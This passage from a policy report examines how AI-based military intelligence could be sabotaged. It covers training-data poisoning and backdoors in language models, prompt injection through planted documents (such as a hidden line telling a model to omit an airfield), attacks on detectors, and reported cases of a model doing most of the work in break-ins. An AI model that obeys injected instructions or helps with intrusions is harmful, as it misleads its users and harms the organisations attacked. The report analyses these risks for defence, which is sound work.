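Researchers used to assume that an attacker had to control a fixed share of a language model's training text, for example 0.1 percent, which would mean an impractical number of documents for a large model. Souly, Rando and colleagues (2025), in *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples*, tested this by training 72 models from scratch, with 600 million to 13 billion parameters. They added 100, 250 or 500 poisoned documents, each containing a trigger phrase followed by gibberish, to the training text.

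With 250 poisoned documents, models of every size learned to produce gibberish after the trigger and otherwise wrote normally, but with 100 the attack failed. The largest models had trained on more than 20 times as much clean text as the smallest, and the 250 documents made up only 0.00016 percent of their training text. When Souly and colleagues adapted existing models to a task, success again depended mainly on the number of poisoned examples, even when they increased the clean ones from 1,000 to 100,000.

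This makes poisoning look much more practical, because anyone can publish 250 web pages. Carlini and colleagues had earlier estimated that an attacker could manipulate up to 6.5 percent of the text that developers take from Wikipedia.

250 pages might not be enough to corrupt an intelligence summary. A backdoor that made a model leave out one country's missile movements would have to be much subtler than one that made it produce gibberish, which is easy to teach and easy to notice. Souly and colleagues say that more complex behaviour may need more data. They also didn't test whether the backdoors survive the later training that turns a raw model into a usable assistant. In a related experiment, further training on clean text gradually weakened a backdoor that made a model switch from English to German.

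### False text for a sound model

A rival may be able to mislead a language model without tampering with it, by writing some of the foreign news, speeches and intercepted messages it summarises. Suppose Belarus had planted 20 stories on local news sites placing the Oreshnik missiles near Slutsk. A model might report that 20 sources agreed, when all the stories came from the same office. A human analyst could make the same mistake, but would at least have seen how similar the stories were.

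A document can also contain instructions aimed at the model, a technique called prompt injection. An attacker might add a line of tiny text telling the model to leave out any mention of a certain airfield. A person would find this odd and ignore it, but a language model may obey because it receives the document and its user's request as one stream of text and can't always distinguish the user's instructions from the document's.

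Secrecy is only a partial defence, because a state that suspects a rival is listening to its radios can send false messages for the rival's model to summarise. The cheap fake radio traffic that Fetter and Sankaran describe would serve this purpose. The safest check is to read the original documents, but states use the model because nobody has time to read them.

### What the defences cost

Developers can defend against evasion with adversarial training, in which they attack their own model while training it and teach it the right answers. This takes more computing, because the program has to create new attacks throughout training, and it tends to make the model worse at ordinary pictures. *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks*, published by Madry and colleagues in 2017, reports a test on small photographs of animals and vehicles. Adversarial training raised accuracy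 under a strong attack from about 4 percent to 46 percent, but lowered accuracy on normal pictures from about 95 percent to 87 percent. Later methods have done better.

Cannaday and colleagues' search covered 19.7 million squares. In a search that size, a defence that caused one extra false alarm in every 100,000 squares would give analysts nearly 200 more false alarms to check.

IARPA, the research agency of the US intelligence community, has a programme called TrojAI for detecting backdoors in finished models. Teams receive a batch of models and have to work out which ones contain a backdoor. One common method searches for the smallest change to a picture that flips the model's answer. If a very small change works on almost every picture, it may be the backdoor's trigger.

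This works best for models that give each picture a single label. Detectors, which an intelligence agency uses to look for launchers, produce many boxes and labels at once, so there is far more to search. *Detecting Backdoors in Object Detection via Pre-NMS Prediction Distribution Shift* tested existing defences, including one designed for detectors, and found that none worked well against attacks on a whole scene. The paper may be biased against the older defences because it proposes its own, but its explanation for their failure is convincing.

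Red-teaming means having a friendly team attack a system before an enemy does. DARPA set up its SABER programme to do this to AI systems intended for the battlefield, not just to models on a laboratory computer. This should answer some questions that laboratory tests leave open, such as whether a patch still works through a real camera. A red team can show that an attack works, but it can't show that a system is secure, because an enemy with more time or a better idea may succeed where the red team failed.

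### Between the laboratory and a real search

Du and colleagues assumed that the attacker knew everything about the detector, which they describe as the worst case for the defender. They point out that this can be realistic if the detector comes from open software or the attacker reverse-engineers it. An attacker would have only partial knowledge of a secret military model built on a free one such as DINOv2. The attacker could design a patch for the free model, but wouldn't know how much the secret training had changed it.

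A launcher also has to evade detection repeatedly. Suppose a pattern fools the camera's model in 80 percent of pictures. If each picture were an independent test, the launcher would have about a 33 percent chance of going undetected in all five of a set of five pictures. But the pictures are not independent, because a pattern that fools a model one day will probably fool it the next in similar light. The launcher would also need a separate method for fooling radar. If that worked 69 percent of the time, as the four reflectors did in simulation, the chance of fooling both sensors on a single pass would be about 55 percent.

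Human checks help much more against false alarms than against missed launchers. If an attacker causes a model to detect a launcher that isn't there, an analyst can look at the picture and dismiss the alert. But when the attacker hides a real launcher, the model raises no alert, and the picture may never reach an analyst, who would easily notice a strange pattern on the roof of a truck. Pierson's proposal that machines make the first pass by default would make this problem worse unless analysts also checked a sample of the pictures the model had not flagged.

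The searcher could respond by lowering the model's reporting threshold. If the model reported everything scoring above 0.25, it would again report a launcher whose score had dropped from 0.9 to 0.3, but it would also report many timber lorries and fuel tankers. Analysts would have to check them all while the launcher kept moving.

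## Recorded attacks on sensors, networks and suppliers

Most recorded attacks outside the laboratory have been cruder than a computed pattern or a backdoor. People have laid car tyres on bombers, jammed radio signals, erased modems and broken into software companies. Few of these attacks were aimed at AI, but *How NATO can integrate AI to prevail in future algorithmic warfare* (Kunertova, 2026) argues that military AI has much the same weaknesses as older computer systems, although more depends on it.

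In the table, "confirmed" means the victim acknowledged the incident or outsiders could check it. "Attributed" means a government has also named a culprit. "Claimed" means the account comes only from an interested party.

| Incident | Setting | Status |
|---|---|---|
| Tyres and painted silhouettes at Russian bomber bases, from 2023 | War | Confirmed, but the purpose is an inference |
| Interference over Crimea, 2023 | War | Confirmed, but perhaps not deliberate |
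| Chinese laser aimed at a US satellite, 2006 | Peacetime | Attributed |
| Interference with the Landsat 7 and Terra satellites, 2007–2008 | Peacetime | Confirmed, culprit unproven |
| Break-in at the US weather agency, 2014 | Peacetime | Confirmed; a congressman blamed China |
| Viasat modems erased, 2022 | War | Attributed to Russia |
| Russian satellite data centre wiped, 2024 | War | Claimed by Ukraine |
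| SolarWinds software compromised, 2020 | Peacetime | Attributed to Russia |
| Altered satellite pictures of the MH17 shootdown, 2014 | War | Found by independent researchers |
| Commercial images withheld, 2025 and 2026 | War | Reported by suppliers; not an attack |

None of these incidents happened in a crisis between nuclear-armed states, which is when sabotage would be most dangerous. The Viasat attack came about an hour before Russia invaded Ukraine, but Ukraine has no nuclear weapons.

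### Tyres, paint and decoys

By autumn 2023 Russia was laying tyres on its heavy bombers at Engels-2, an air base about 300 miles from Ukraine. The War Zone's *Russia Really Is Using Tires To Protect Its Bombers From Attack* describes satellite pictures of tyres on at least five Tu-95MS and three Tu-160 bombers, both nuclear-capable types. A year later DroneXL (2024), citing the Barents Observer, reported up to 20 tyres on each wing of Tu-95MS bombers at Olenya, a base inside the Arctic Circle.

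The War Zone's *Russia Covering Aircraft With Tires Is About Confusing Image-Matching Missile Seekers* (2024) explains the tyres as a way to confuse missiles that compare sensor images with stored pictures of the target. Ukraine had recently acquired missiles said to work this way. Some observers instead took the tyres for armour against small drones. Schuyler Moore, then chief technology officer of US Central Command, supported the image-matching explanation when she said that with tyres on the wings "a lot of computer vision models have difficulty identifying that that's a plane". Her remark is useful evidence about the software, but she gave no test results and could not know for certain what Russian commanders intended.

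The effect she described is plausible, since even a random pattern on a car's roof badly degraded the performance of the detector that Woo and Lee tested. But people could still recognise the bombers in ordinary commercial images. Whatever effect the tyres had on software, they did not prevent Ukrainian drones from striking Olenya, one of the bases attacked in June 2025.

Moore's main point was that soldiers who notice a new disguise should be able to label pictures of it themselves and have the model retrained. If that takes six months, she said, the enemy can put something else on the wings the next day and break the model again. The hider has a large cost advantage because old tyres are nearly free and every retraining needs new labelled pictures.

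Russia has also painted silhouettes of bombers on the tarmac at Engels-2, and a silhouette of a submarine with a fake tower appeared at a naval base. A flat painting can fool an optical camera, but it casts no shadow and doesn't reflect radar as an aircraft does, so comparing the optical image with a SAR image should expose it. Inflatable decoys have the right shape, but General David Allvin, then chief of staff of the US Air Force, said in 2024 that advanced algorithms would discount an inflatable F-35 immediately. He said a good decoy must also copy the real aircraft's signature and daily routine.

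### Radar interference, lasers and jamming

A strong transmitter on a radar satellite's frequency can drown out the echoes the satellite uses to form images. Jingjie He cites November 2023 articles in two specialist publications, Naval News and Universe Space Tech, that reported on interference over Crimea. Such interference typically appears as bright stripes across a radar image. An air-defence radar that happens to share the satellite's frequency produces the same stripes in normal operation, so the interference may not be an attack.

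A laser can temporarily dazzle an optical satellite's sensor or, at higher power, permanently damage it. In 2006 Donald Kerr, then director of the US National Reconnaissance Office, confirmed that a Chinese laser had illuminated an American satellite, but said it had not materially reduced the satellite's ability to collect intelligence.

FedScoop's *China, Russia may soon field more capable counterspace weapons, DIA says* (2022) summarises the DIA's 2022 survey of space threats, which lists a Russian ground-based laser called Peresvet that can blind satellite sensors. In December 2019 the chief of Russia's General Staff, Valery Gerasimov, said the military had deployed Peresvet with five divisions of mobile nuclear missiles to conceal their movements. If that is true, Russia is already equipped to blind the satellites that look for its missile trucks. But the satellites' operators would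 probably notice the laser and know roughly where it came from, so they could infer that Russia was hiding something in the area.

CSIS's 2025 assessment of space threats, reposted by The Republic of Agora (2025), found no public indication that any country had tested or used a laser dazzler since the previous year's edition. Such tests or attacks could still have happened, because a country whose satellite was dazzled may stay quiet to avoid confirming to the attacker that the laser worked.

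Jamming of communications and navigation signals is much more common. RNT Foundation's *ASATs, debris, EW… Global Counter-space Report* (2026) notes an extensive increase in jamming in Iran, along with spoofing of Starlink, SpaceX's satellite internet service. Spoofing means sending false signals that a receiver accepts as real. The information dates from 28 February 2026 at the latest, the day the second Iran war began, so the increase wasn't a response to that war.

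According to New Space Economy's *Global Counterspace Capabilities 2026 and the Shift Toward Everyday Space Conflict* (2026), other countries have also mostly used non-destructive methods in actual conflicts, such as jamming and cyber intrusion, even though research into satellite weapons is spreading.

### Links and ground stations

In 2007 and 2008 someone interfered with two American Earth-observation satellites, Landsat 7 and Terra. In 2011 the US-China Economic and Security Review Commission, which advises Congress, described four episodes, the longest lasting at least 12 minutes. It said the intruder had completed every step needed to command Terra but had sent no commands. NASA confirmed two suspicious events involving Terra and said that nobody had captured or manipulated its data. The commission thought the methods matched Chinese military writings but did not claim to have proved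 that China was responsible. China denied involvement.

Both satellites do civilian science, so the intruder gained little intelligence that wasn't already public. The intruder was probably practising for a war or exploring rather than spying.

In 2014 intruders broke into the computers of NOAA, the US weather agency. A congressman, Frank Wolf, said the agency had told him that China was responsible. NOAA stopped supplying some satellite data while it dealt with the breach. An intelligence agency that found an intruder during a crisis would face a harder version of the same choice between using data it couldn't trust and having none.

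The best-documented attack on a satellite network took place on 24 February 2022. Intruders entered the ground network of KA-SAT, a communications satellite owned by the American company Viasat, and sent commands that erased part of the memory in tens of thousands of customer modems. The satellite kept working. In May 2022 the United States, the United Kingdom and the European Union blamed Russia.

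How much this hurt Ukraine's defence is less clear. Victor Zhora, a senior Ukrainian cyber official, at first called it a huge loss of communications, but later said the armed forces had mainly relied on other links. The damage also spread beyond Ukraine, where operators lost remote contact with about 5,800 wind turbines, mostly in Germany. Russia probably wasn't aiming at the German turbines, but Germany belongs to a nuclear-armed alliance. An attack on a shared intelligence network could spread in the same way to a country the attacker wanted to keep out of the war.

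In January 2024 Ukraine's military intelligence service said that volunteer hackers had destroyed a satellite data archive at the far-eastern branch of Planeta, a Russian state centre that processes data from weather and other Earth-observation satellites. It said they had wiped 280 servers and two petabytes of data, but those figures come only from Ukraine. Two petabytes is about as much as Maxar's satellites collected in a month in 2020. Losing that much would matter most for change detection, which compares new images with older ones, though backups could reduce the harm.

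### Software and model suppliers

An attacker who compromises a supplier can gain access to many of its customers at once. In December 2020 investigators discovered that intruders had hidden malicious code in updates to Orion, network-management software made by the American company SolarWinds. About 18,000 customers had installed the updates, which had been available since March. The intruders exploited only a small share of these customers, including nine US federal agencies. The US government attributed the operation to Russia's foreign intelligence service in April 2021 and treated it as espionage.

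AI models can also contain malicious code. In early 2024 the security company JFrog found about 100 harmful models on Hugging Face, a website where developers share AI models. Opening some of these files could give a stranger control of the user's computer. A few may have been researchers' experiments. Scanners can look for such code, but not for a backdoor stored in a model's parameters.

### Cutting off images without an attack

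A supplier can also stop an intelligence pipeline by refusing to serve a customer. In March 2025 the United States suspended Ukraine's access to a government service that distributes Maxar's satellite images, then restored it within days. The Tribune's *China poses a serious threat to American space dominance* (2026) says that American restrictions on Starshield, SpaceX's satellite service for governments, immediately reduced Ukraine's ability to target Russian forces, but gives no date or figures.

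Planet said that during the 2026 Iran war, the US government asked commercial providers to withhold recent images of Iran and nearby conflict areas, according to the news aggregator Particle.news' *DIA Flags Chinese AI Firms Tracking U.S. Forces*. Planet had already been delaying its Middle East images by 14 days, which made them useless for following missile trucks.

Withholding images is not sabotage under this report's definition, because nobody corrupts or disables anything. But suppose a small nuclear-armed state relies on a foreign company's images to watch its rival, and the images stop arriving as a war begins. The state's leaders could reasonably suspect that the rival had arranged the cut-off to hide preparations for an attack, even if the company was only protecting troops.

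The state could reduce this risk by buying from companies in several countries. Iran, for example, had Chinese sources.

### Forged satellite pictures

An attacker can also corrupt a pipeline by supplying fake satellite images. After a missile destroyed Malaysia Airlines flight MH17 over eastern Ukraine in July 2014, Russia's defence ministry published satellite pictures that seemed to implicate Ukraine. Two years later a team including Jeffrey Lewis, who later helped locate the Krichev site, examined the pictures with forensic software and concluded that they had been altered. In November 2014 Russian state television also showed a supposed satellite picture of a fighter jet firing at the airliner. Bloggers soon identified it as a composite of existing images.

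These forgeries took some skill with editing software, and generative AI makes the work easier. In 2021 Bo Zhao of the University of Washington and colleagues used a generative adversarial network to redraw part of Tacoma so that it looked like Seattle or Beijing from above. They also trained software that recognised most of their fakes, but a detector trained on one generator's fakes may miss those made by another.

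A state with its own satellites can check a suspicious picture by photographing the place again, but one that depends on bought or published pictures has to trust whoever supplied them or buy a new picture from another supplier. A forgery can also reach a well-equipped agency indirectly, if its language model summarises a news story that describes the picture, or if its developers collect training images from the internet. In a crisis, a forgery may affect a leader's decision even if the leader believes it for only a few hours, before anyone can check it.

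### Weapons that could blind satellites

The DIA's report *Challenges to Security in Space* is mainly about what states could do to satellites in a war. The agency released the third edition on 26 October 2026, using information current to July, according to The Vanguard USA's *DIA says China could field orbital directed-energy weapons* (2026).

According to The Tribune's summary of the report, China has several ground-based lasers that can disrupt or damage satellites in low orbit, and by the late 2020s it may have stronger ones, including some in space. It can also jam satellites and attack them through computer networks. The Vanguard USA reports that Chinese forces routinely practise jamming satellite links in exercises, and that the Chinese satellite TJS-3 came within ten kilometres of other countries' spacecraft several times in 2023.

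Forecasts in such reports deserve some caution. In 2022 the DIA wrote that by the mid-to-late 2020s China might have lasers strong enough to damage a satellite's structure as well as its camera. The summaries of the 2026 edition don't make clear whether China now has such lasers.

China destroyed one of its own weather satellites with a missile in 2007, and the U.S. Space Force's *Space Threat Fact Sheet* says China has since developed this capability into an operational weapon. Such strikes leave debris that also threatens the attacker's satellites. American, Russian, Chinese and Indian tests have produced 6,904 catalogued pieces, of which 2,773 are still in orbit, according to the Secure World Foundation (2026). China has more to lose from debris than it did in 2018 because it now has over 510 reconnaissance satellites, about three times as many.

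Another reason to prefer lasers and jammers is that an attacker can choose how much harm to do. The DIA thinks Chinese strategists very likely believe they could demonstrate such weapons in a crisis to threaten an enemy's satellites, or use them to wear the satellites down before a war. It also reports that Chinese military researchers consider space weapons more controllable than nuclear deterrence. But this control depends on the victim understanding that the harm is limited.

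The DIA's report describes a Russian satellite that would carry a nuclear bomb. The agency warns that it could suddenly disable or degrade thousands of satellites belonging to many countries (David, 2026, *Russia is developing a nuclear space weapon, US intelligence report finds*). General Stephen Whiting, as head of US Space Command, also told senators that Russia was pursuing such a weapon (*Whiting opening statement*). In 2024 the DIA's director said that the agency had followed the project for almost a decade and thought Russia was "getting close" (VOA, *Russia, China taking space into dangerous territory, US says*). The White House said at the time that Russia had not deployed the weapon.

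Russia denies the accusation, which its deputy foreign minister, Sergei Ryabkov, called "fake news". Russia says that Cosmos 2553, a satellite that US intelligence links to the project, tests electronics under radiation. The American claim comes from a rival government and rests on secret intelligence.

In 1962 the United States set off a nuclear weapon about 400 kilometres up in a test called Starfish Prime, and the radiation damaged roughly a third of the satellites then in low orbit. A similar explosion today would endanger most of the satellites that photograph the ground, including Russia's. Most American early-warning satellites orbit much higher and might survive. If they did, the United States could still detect missile launches but would have lost much of its ability to watch the launchers beforehand.

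The DIA is part of the US military, which wants money for its own space weapons. *US intelligence hypes Chinese, Russian space threats* (2026), an article in the Chinese state newspaper Global Times, accuses the agency of exaggerating to justify an American build-up. The article points out that on 14 September 2026 the US Air Force secretary, Troy Meink, acknowledged that the United States already had weapons in orbit. China and Russia therefore have their own reasons to worry about their satellites, though this doesn't show that the DIA is wrong about either country.

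### How AI makes break-ins cheaper

Breaking into a network used to take a skilled team weeks or months, so attackers had to choose their targets carefully. AI can now do some of that work. In August 2025 Anthropic reported that a single criminal had used its Claude model to help steal data from at least 17 organisations. In November it reported that a group it believed was working for the Chinese state had used Claude against about 30 organisations, including technology companies and government agencies, and had broken into a few of them.

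Anthropic estimated that the AI had done 80 to 90 percent of the work in the second case, with people stepping in only for a few important decisions. If human labour limited the group, the same number of people could attack five to ten times as many targets. Anthropic is the only source for that estimate, and it published few technical details. It also said that Claude had sometimes invented results, such as passwords that didn't work, so the attackers had to check its output. China denied involvement. Models have improved a good deal since then, so the 2025 cases probably understate what an attacker could do now.

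AI makes break-ins easier, but this matters less for a classified network with no internet connection than for the many companies that supply it. A firm that labels pictures, a small satellite operator or the maker of one software component may once have been too minor for a skilled team to attack. AI also makes it easier to deceive the people who work there. Kunertova concludes that people are the most vulnerable part of a military AI system, partly because they fall for fraudulent messages. A language model can write such messages in any language. Defenders can also use AI to find weaknesses first, but a small supplier may not have anyone with time to fix them.

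### Whether a state has poisoned a rival's intelligence model

None of the incidents above involved a state poisoning another state's intelligence model. The closest case is a campaign that may have targeted public chatbots. In March 2025 NewsGuard, a company that rates news sites, reported that a pro-Russian network called Pravda had published millions of articles the year before, although few people visited its sites. NewsGuard thought the articles were meant for AI systems rather than people, and found that ten leading chatbots repeated the network's false claims about a third of the time.

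A later academic test put the figure at about 5 percent. It also found that chatbots cited the network mostly when there was little else on the subject, which suggests that they found the articles through web searches and had not necessarily absorbed them in training. An intelligence agency's language model could have the same problem when it searches foreign news about an obscure airfield.

A lack of public reports of a poisoned intelligence model would be weak evidence that none exists. The attacker would hide the poisoning to keep using it. A victim that discovered it would also have good reasons to say nothing, because an announcement would show other rivals that its model was unreliable and warn the attacker to try something else. If the chance that some state has done this were initially put at 50 percent, and only one such operation in ten would have become public by now, the lack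 of reports should lower the estimate only to about 47 percent.

The victim of sabotage may not know it is happening. Stuxnet, a malicious program that most experts attribute to the United States and Israel, damaged centrifuges at Iran's Natanz enrichment plant. An early version recorded 21 seconds of normal sensor readings and replayed them in a loop during the attack, so the plant's operators saw nothing wrong. That version was circulating by 2007, but security researchers did not discover Stuxnet until 2010.

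A poisoned model might be even harder to recognise, because models make many mistakes on their own. Kunertova writes that foreign interference gets harder to distinguish from an ordinary failure as military AI becomes more complex. When Maven's models labelled clouds as school buses in Somalia, the developers had no reason to suspect an enemy. If an enemy had caused a subtler mistake, such as overlooking one type of truck, the developers would probably have blamed the training data and collected more pictures.

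## Past cases in which failed or misread surveillance looked like an attack

Military staffs have also made the opposite mistake and suspected an enemy when the cause was innocent. During the Cold War, American and Soviet warning systems several times produced false alarms or went silent in ways that looked like the start of a nuclear attack. None of these systems used a modern trained model, but they automated some of the same work. AI could strengthen some of the checks that exposed these errors and remove others.

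### Silence in 1961 and noise in 1967

On the night of 24 November 1961, the headquarters of Strategic Air Command (SAC), which controlled US bombers and long-range missiles, lost contact with the early-warning radars and with NORAD, the command that watches for attacks on North America. The lines were supposed to follow separate routes, so officers thought they were unlikely to fail together by accident. Cutting them would have been a sensible first move in a Soviet attack, and SAC told its bomber crews to prepare for take-off. Aircraft already flying then reported no sign of an attack. Investigators later found that all the lines ran through a single relay station in Colorado, which had broken down.

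SAC's reasoning was sound, but it wrongly assumed that the lines were independent. If three independent lines each fail on one night in 1,000, all three will fail together on about one night in a billion. If they share a relay that fails on one night in 1,000, all three will fail together about that often. Software that traced every cable could have found the shared relay beforehand. But an AI system whose designers had specified that the lines were independent would have rated the outage as suspicious as SAC did, and it could not have checked visually from an aircraft.

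On 23 May 1967, interference disrupted the warning radars in Greenland, Alaska and England at the same time. Officers first took it for Soviet jamming, which they could have treated as an act of war, and the Air Force began preparing more aircraft. But its solar forecasters, who had been watching an unusually active group of sunspots, told NORAD that a burst of radio waves from the sun had caused the interference. The space scientist Delores Knipp and colleagues, who reconstructed the episode in 2016, concluded that this information probably arrived just in time to keep the aircraft on the ground.

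AI could make this kind of check faster by automatically comparing radar interference with solar data, but it would need access to that data. A model trained only to tell jamming from equipment faults could not have identified solar activity as the cause.

### American computers in 1979 and 1980

On 9 November 1979, US warning screens showed 1,400 Soviet missiles approaching, according to declassified documents collected by the National Security Archive. Missile crews went on the highest alert, bomber crews boarded their planes, and the president's airborne command post took off without him. The Union of Concerned Scientists reports that satellites had still not confirmed an attack six minutes later, and leaders decided against retaliation. Its *A Nuclear False Alarm that Looked Exactly Like the Real Thing* explains that radar sites detected no missiles either, and that relations with Moscow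 were calm enough for officers to be sceptical from the start.

The missiles came from a simulated attack. The Union of Concerned Scientists attributes the error to a technician who loaded a training tape by mistake, while the National Security Archive's *The 3 A.M. Phone Call* attributes it to routine testing on an overworked computer. In both accounts, the false data entered the system after the sensors, so people could expose it by asking the sensor sites directly. An AI model at each radar site could have helped them do this. A model that received only the central computer's combined picture would have had no data that contradicted the simulation. Lin objected to relying on AI for warning for this reason.

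On 3 June 1980, US warning screens showed two missiles, then none, then 200, according to The Black Vault's *False Nuclear Attack Warning June 3 1980*. NORAD's computers constantly sent test messages in the same format as a real warning, with zeros in place of the number of missiles. A faulty chip had replaced some of the zeros with twos. Officers noticed that the numbers made no sense, but some bomber crews had already gone to their aircraft.

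Three days later the computers produced almost the same warning. A White House memo, *Another False Tactical Warning of a Missile Attack* (1980), reports that some bomber crews started their engines, but that staff dealt with the alarm without the high-level conference call they had held on 3 June.

The jumps in the numbers were the best reason to doubt the alarm. An AI system designed to spot anomalies would probably have flagged them, but one designed to give leaders a single clear estimate might have smoothed them out.

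### Petrov's five missiles

Shortly after midnight on 26 September 1983, Soviet satellites reported that the United States had launched five missiles. The computer gave the alert its highest confidence level. The duty officer, Lieutenant Colonel Stanislav Petrov, nevertheless reported a malfunction, as Nazir and Imtiaz describe in *The Algorithm and the Bomb*. The system had registered sunlight reflecting off clouds as missiles in flight. Petrov later explained that he expected a real attack to involve far more missiles, and that he didn't trust the new satellites. Ground radars also detected nothing.

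If Petrov had reported an attack, his superiors could also have wondered about the five missiles and waited for the radars. Nazir and Imtiaz therefore seem to overstate the risk when they write that Soviet retaliation would have been almost certain. But *The Soviet "War Scare"* (1990), a report by the US President's Foreign Intelligence Advisory Board, estimates that Soviet leaders would have had no more than ten minutes to decide in most circumstances.

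Petrov could overrule the computer because he knew how the satellites worked and how they might fail. Nazir and Imtiaz argue that an official can't do this with an AI model whose reasoning nobody can reconstruct. A better model might have recognised the reflection, but only if its developers had recorded similar ones, and the system had begun covering all the American missile fields only that year. Petrov's other argument was about how wars start, and a model given only infrared images couldn't make it. McDonnell and colleagues write that AI could lengthen or shorten decision times, and they warn that operators may lose their skills. An officer who had only ever seen an AI system give correct answers might not have known enough to doubt it.

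### RYAN's computer and its spies

Soviet leaders had been looking for signs of an American attack for two years by then. According to a CIA study (1997), Soviet intelligence services went on alert in 1981 and began a collection programme called RYAN, from the Russian words for "nuclear missile attack". History News Network's *The Soviet Side of the 1983 War Scare* reports that Yuri Andropov, who ran the KGB and later led the country, told its officers that their main objective was "not to miss" the enemy's preparations. An order like that has the same effect as lowering a detector's threshold, because officers have more to fear from missing an attack than from raising a false alarm.

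Accounts of RYAN often confuse a computer model of the balance of power with a list of warning signs for spies to watch. According to the President's Foreign Intelligence Advisory Board, the KGB began using the model in 1979. It combined 40,000 weighted items of military, political and economic data, reportedly chosen because Soviet experts thought such factors had decided the Second World War. About 200 people updated the data, and the Politburo, the Soviet Union's ruling committee, reportedly received results every month.

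The model gave the United States a fixed score of 100. The KGB considered the Soviet Union safe at 60 and would have preferred 70. By 1984 the Soviet score had fallen to 45. If it fell below 40, the KGB and the military were to warn the political leaders that they could no longer guarantee the country's security. The report also contains a claim that the Soviet Union would attack first within weeks of the score falling below 40, but censors removed the words that would show where the claim came from.

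This score measured Soviet power relative to American power, so it could not show that an attack was coming. KGB analysts assumed that the United States might attack if it became strong enough, so a long Soviet economic decline appeared in the model as a growing military threat. Because the American score was fixed, the Soviet score would also fall whenever the United States grew faster. If American power had grown by 12.5 percent while Soviet power and American intentions stayed the same, the score would have fallen from 45 to the critical 40.

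Nobody has shown how much the Politburo relied on the model. The board found no evidence that any military plan was tied to it, but suspected that it appealed to Soviet leaders because almost all of them had trained as engineers. According to a copy of the CIA study held by the Margaret Thatcher Foundation, the output of a KGB computer program had already indicated in early 1981 that the Soviet Union was losing the Cold War. That forecast was fairly accurate, but it was of little use in judging whether the United States would start a nuclear war.

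The part of RYAN that relied on spies is better documented, thanks to East German files. *Forecasting Nuclear War*, by Schaefer, Jones and Fischer, describes a KGB catalogue from late 1984 that lists 292 signs of a coming attack. In February 1983, KGB officers in London had received orders to watch places and people including blood banks, possible shelters and the heads of churches and banks. Other signs included the slaughter of large numbers of cattle and activity in the White House car park. Some signs were based on how the Soviet bloc itself would prepare for war, and Fischer suspects that the KGB also drew on Germany's surprise attack in 1941. The KGB had no past nuclear attack to learn from, and developers of an AI warning system would have the same problem.

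With 292 signs to watch, officers would see some every month for innocent reasons. If each sign had a 5 percent chance of appearing in an ordinary month, they would find about 15. A military exercise could produce many more, since troop flights, protective clothing and new radio procedures were all on the list. These signs would look like separate pieces of evidence even though they had a single cause. The KGB and its East German partners apparently never ranked or weighted the signs, and Fischer found no record of how many it would take to raise an alarm.

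The list of warning signs could also miss a real attack. In *Stasi Note on Meeting with KGB Experts on the RYAN Problem* (1984), Wolf, the head of East Germany's foreign intelligence service, records a KGB general as saying that an attack might come without all of the listed preparations, because about a third of Western nuclear forces were always ready to fire. The general also worried about being deceived by the large number of signs.

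Oleg Gordievsky, a KGB officer in London who was secretly working for Britain, said that officers abroad had to report alarming information even when they doubted it. The reports alarmed Moscow, which demanded more. But the last chairman of the KGB, Vadim Bakatin, called RYAN window dressing and said its regular reports amounted to assurances that a given country wasn't about to drop nuclear bombs. Both descriptions could be accurate for different years. The surviving monthly summaries begin in 1986 and correctly describe a 1987 NATO nuclear exercise as a simulation.

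A modern AI system could collect most of these signs without relying on frightened officers abroad, and developers could test how often each appears in peacetime. But it would still look for the signs the KGB chose, and it would be vulnerable to anyone who learned the list. Britain knew about RYAN from early 1983 through Gordievsky and a Czechoslovak intelligence officer, according to Colom Piella (2024), in *¿Un ataque con misiles nucleares?*. There is no evidence that Britain fed RYAN false signs, but an enemy with that knowledge could have done so without hacking a computer.

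### How close the 1983 war scare came to war

NATO held the exercise Able Archer 83 from 7 to 11 November 1983 (Unredacted, *Able Archer 83 Less Frightening Than Many Have Claimed*, 2017). Headquarters staff practised the procedures for using nuclear weapons, and during the exercise Soviet air forces in East Germany and Poland went on heightened alert. Leonard Perroots, a senior US Air Force intelligence officer in Europe at the time of the exercise, wrote in a memo that one Soviet air army's alert included preparations to use nuclear weapons immediately (National Security Archive, 2025). American commanders did not raise their own alert, and the exercise ended without incident.

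US intelligence agencies concluded in 1984 that Soviet leaders did not really fear an imminent attack. The advisory board disagreed in 1990, writing that the United States may have put relations with Moscow "on a hair trigger". In the CIA study, Benjamin Fischer also judged that the Soviet fear was closer to genuine than to propaganda, but he later conceded that he had been too impressed by the stark tone of the KGB cables. He now describes the Soviets as nervous but not terrified. Andropov had privately told East Germany's security minister in May 1981, the month he launched RYAN, that the Americans wanted superiority so they could win without a war, though he added that he might be wrong.

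Miles (2020), in *The War Scare That Wasn't*, goes further and argues that RYAN was "nowhere near operational" during Able Archer and that Warsaw Pact observers watched the exercise calmly. Colom Piella agrees that RYAN could not have reported an attack, because it began to operate only in 1984. Wolf's note supports them, since it dates the KGB's special RYAN division to July 1984 and describes real-time computer analysis as still being planned.

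RYAN's computer therefore almost certainly did not bring the world close to war in November 1983. Soviet commanders may still have been frightened, because the air force could have gone on alert without RYAN. Colom Piella accepts that nobody has satisfactorily explained the unusual military activity. A confidential Soviet military article from February 1984, also in the National Security Archive's collection, said that NATO's exercises had become hard to tell from preparations for a real attack. The alert is good evidence that the Soviets were worried, but much weaker evidence that anyone in Moscow was about to order a strike.

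Perroots later asked what might have happened if the Americans had put their own forces on alert in response. The advisory board praised the officers' restraint but noted that they had acted on instinct, without guidance about what the Soviet alert might mean. An AI system that recommended matching every enemy alert would have removed this check. A model trained only to monitor Soviet forces might have removed it too, by reporting the alert correctly but not identifying NATO's exercise as the cause.

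The board wanted analysts to give leaders several possible explanations, each with its probability and the danger of wrongly dismissing it. In 1984 analysts could reasonably have thought Soviet fear was a less likely explanation than propaganda, but wrongly dismissing the fear would have been much more dangerous. An AI system could help produce such comparisons, but a single confidence score leaves out the danger of being wrong.

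### The cases missing from the record

These incidents all ended safely, but that is weaker evidence of safety than it seems. If each of the six (counting the two alarms of June 1980 as one) had a 10 percent chance of causing a nuclear war, there would still have been about a 53 percent chance of all six ending safely. The historical record may also be biased toward safe outcomes, because a nuclear war might have left no historians to study the incident that caused it.

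The average false alarm was less dangerous than the famous cases suggest, because staff usually caught the errors early. A US Senate inquiry counted about 150 false alarms over 18 months in 1979 and 1980, only four of which led commanders to raise the alert level of bombers or missiles.

Much of what the public knows depends on which governments have released their files. A National Security Archive collection describes how, five weeks before the 1979 training scenario appeared on the screens, a radar in Oregon registered a falling space object as a missile launched from a submarine. The public record on China, India, Pakistan and North Korea is far thinner, and governments can also withdraw material they have already released. In 2025 the US State Department republished an official history without 15 pages about Able Archer, including Perroots's memo, after the CIA won a court case over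 releasing the original memo.

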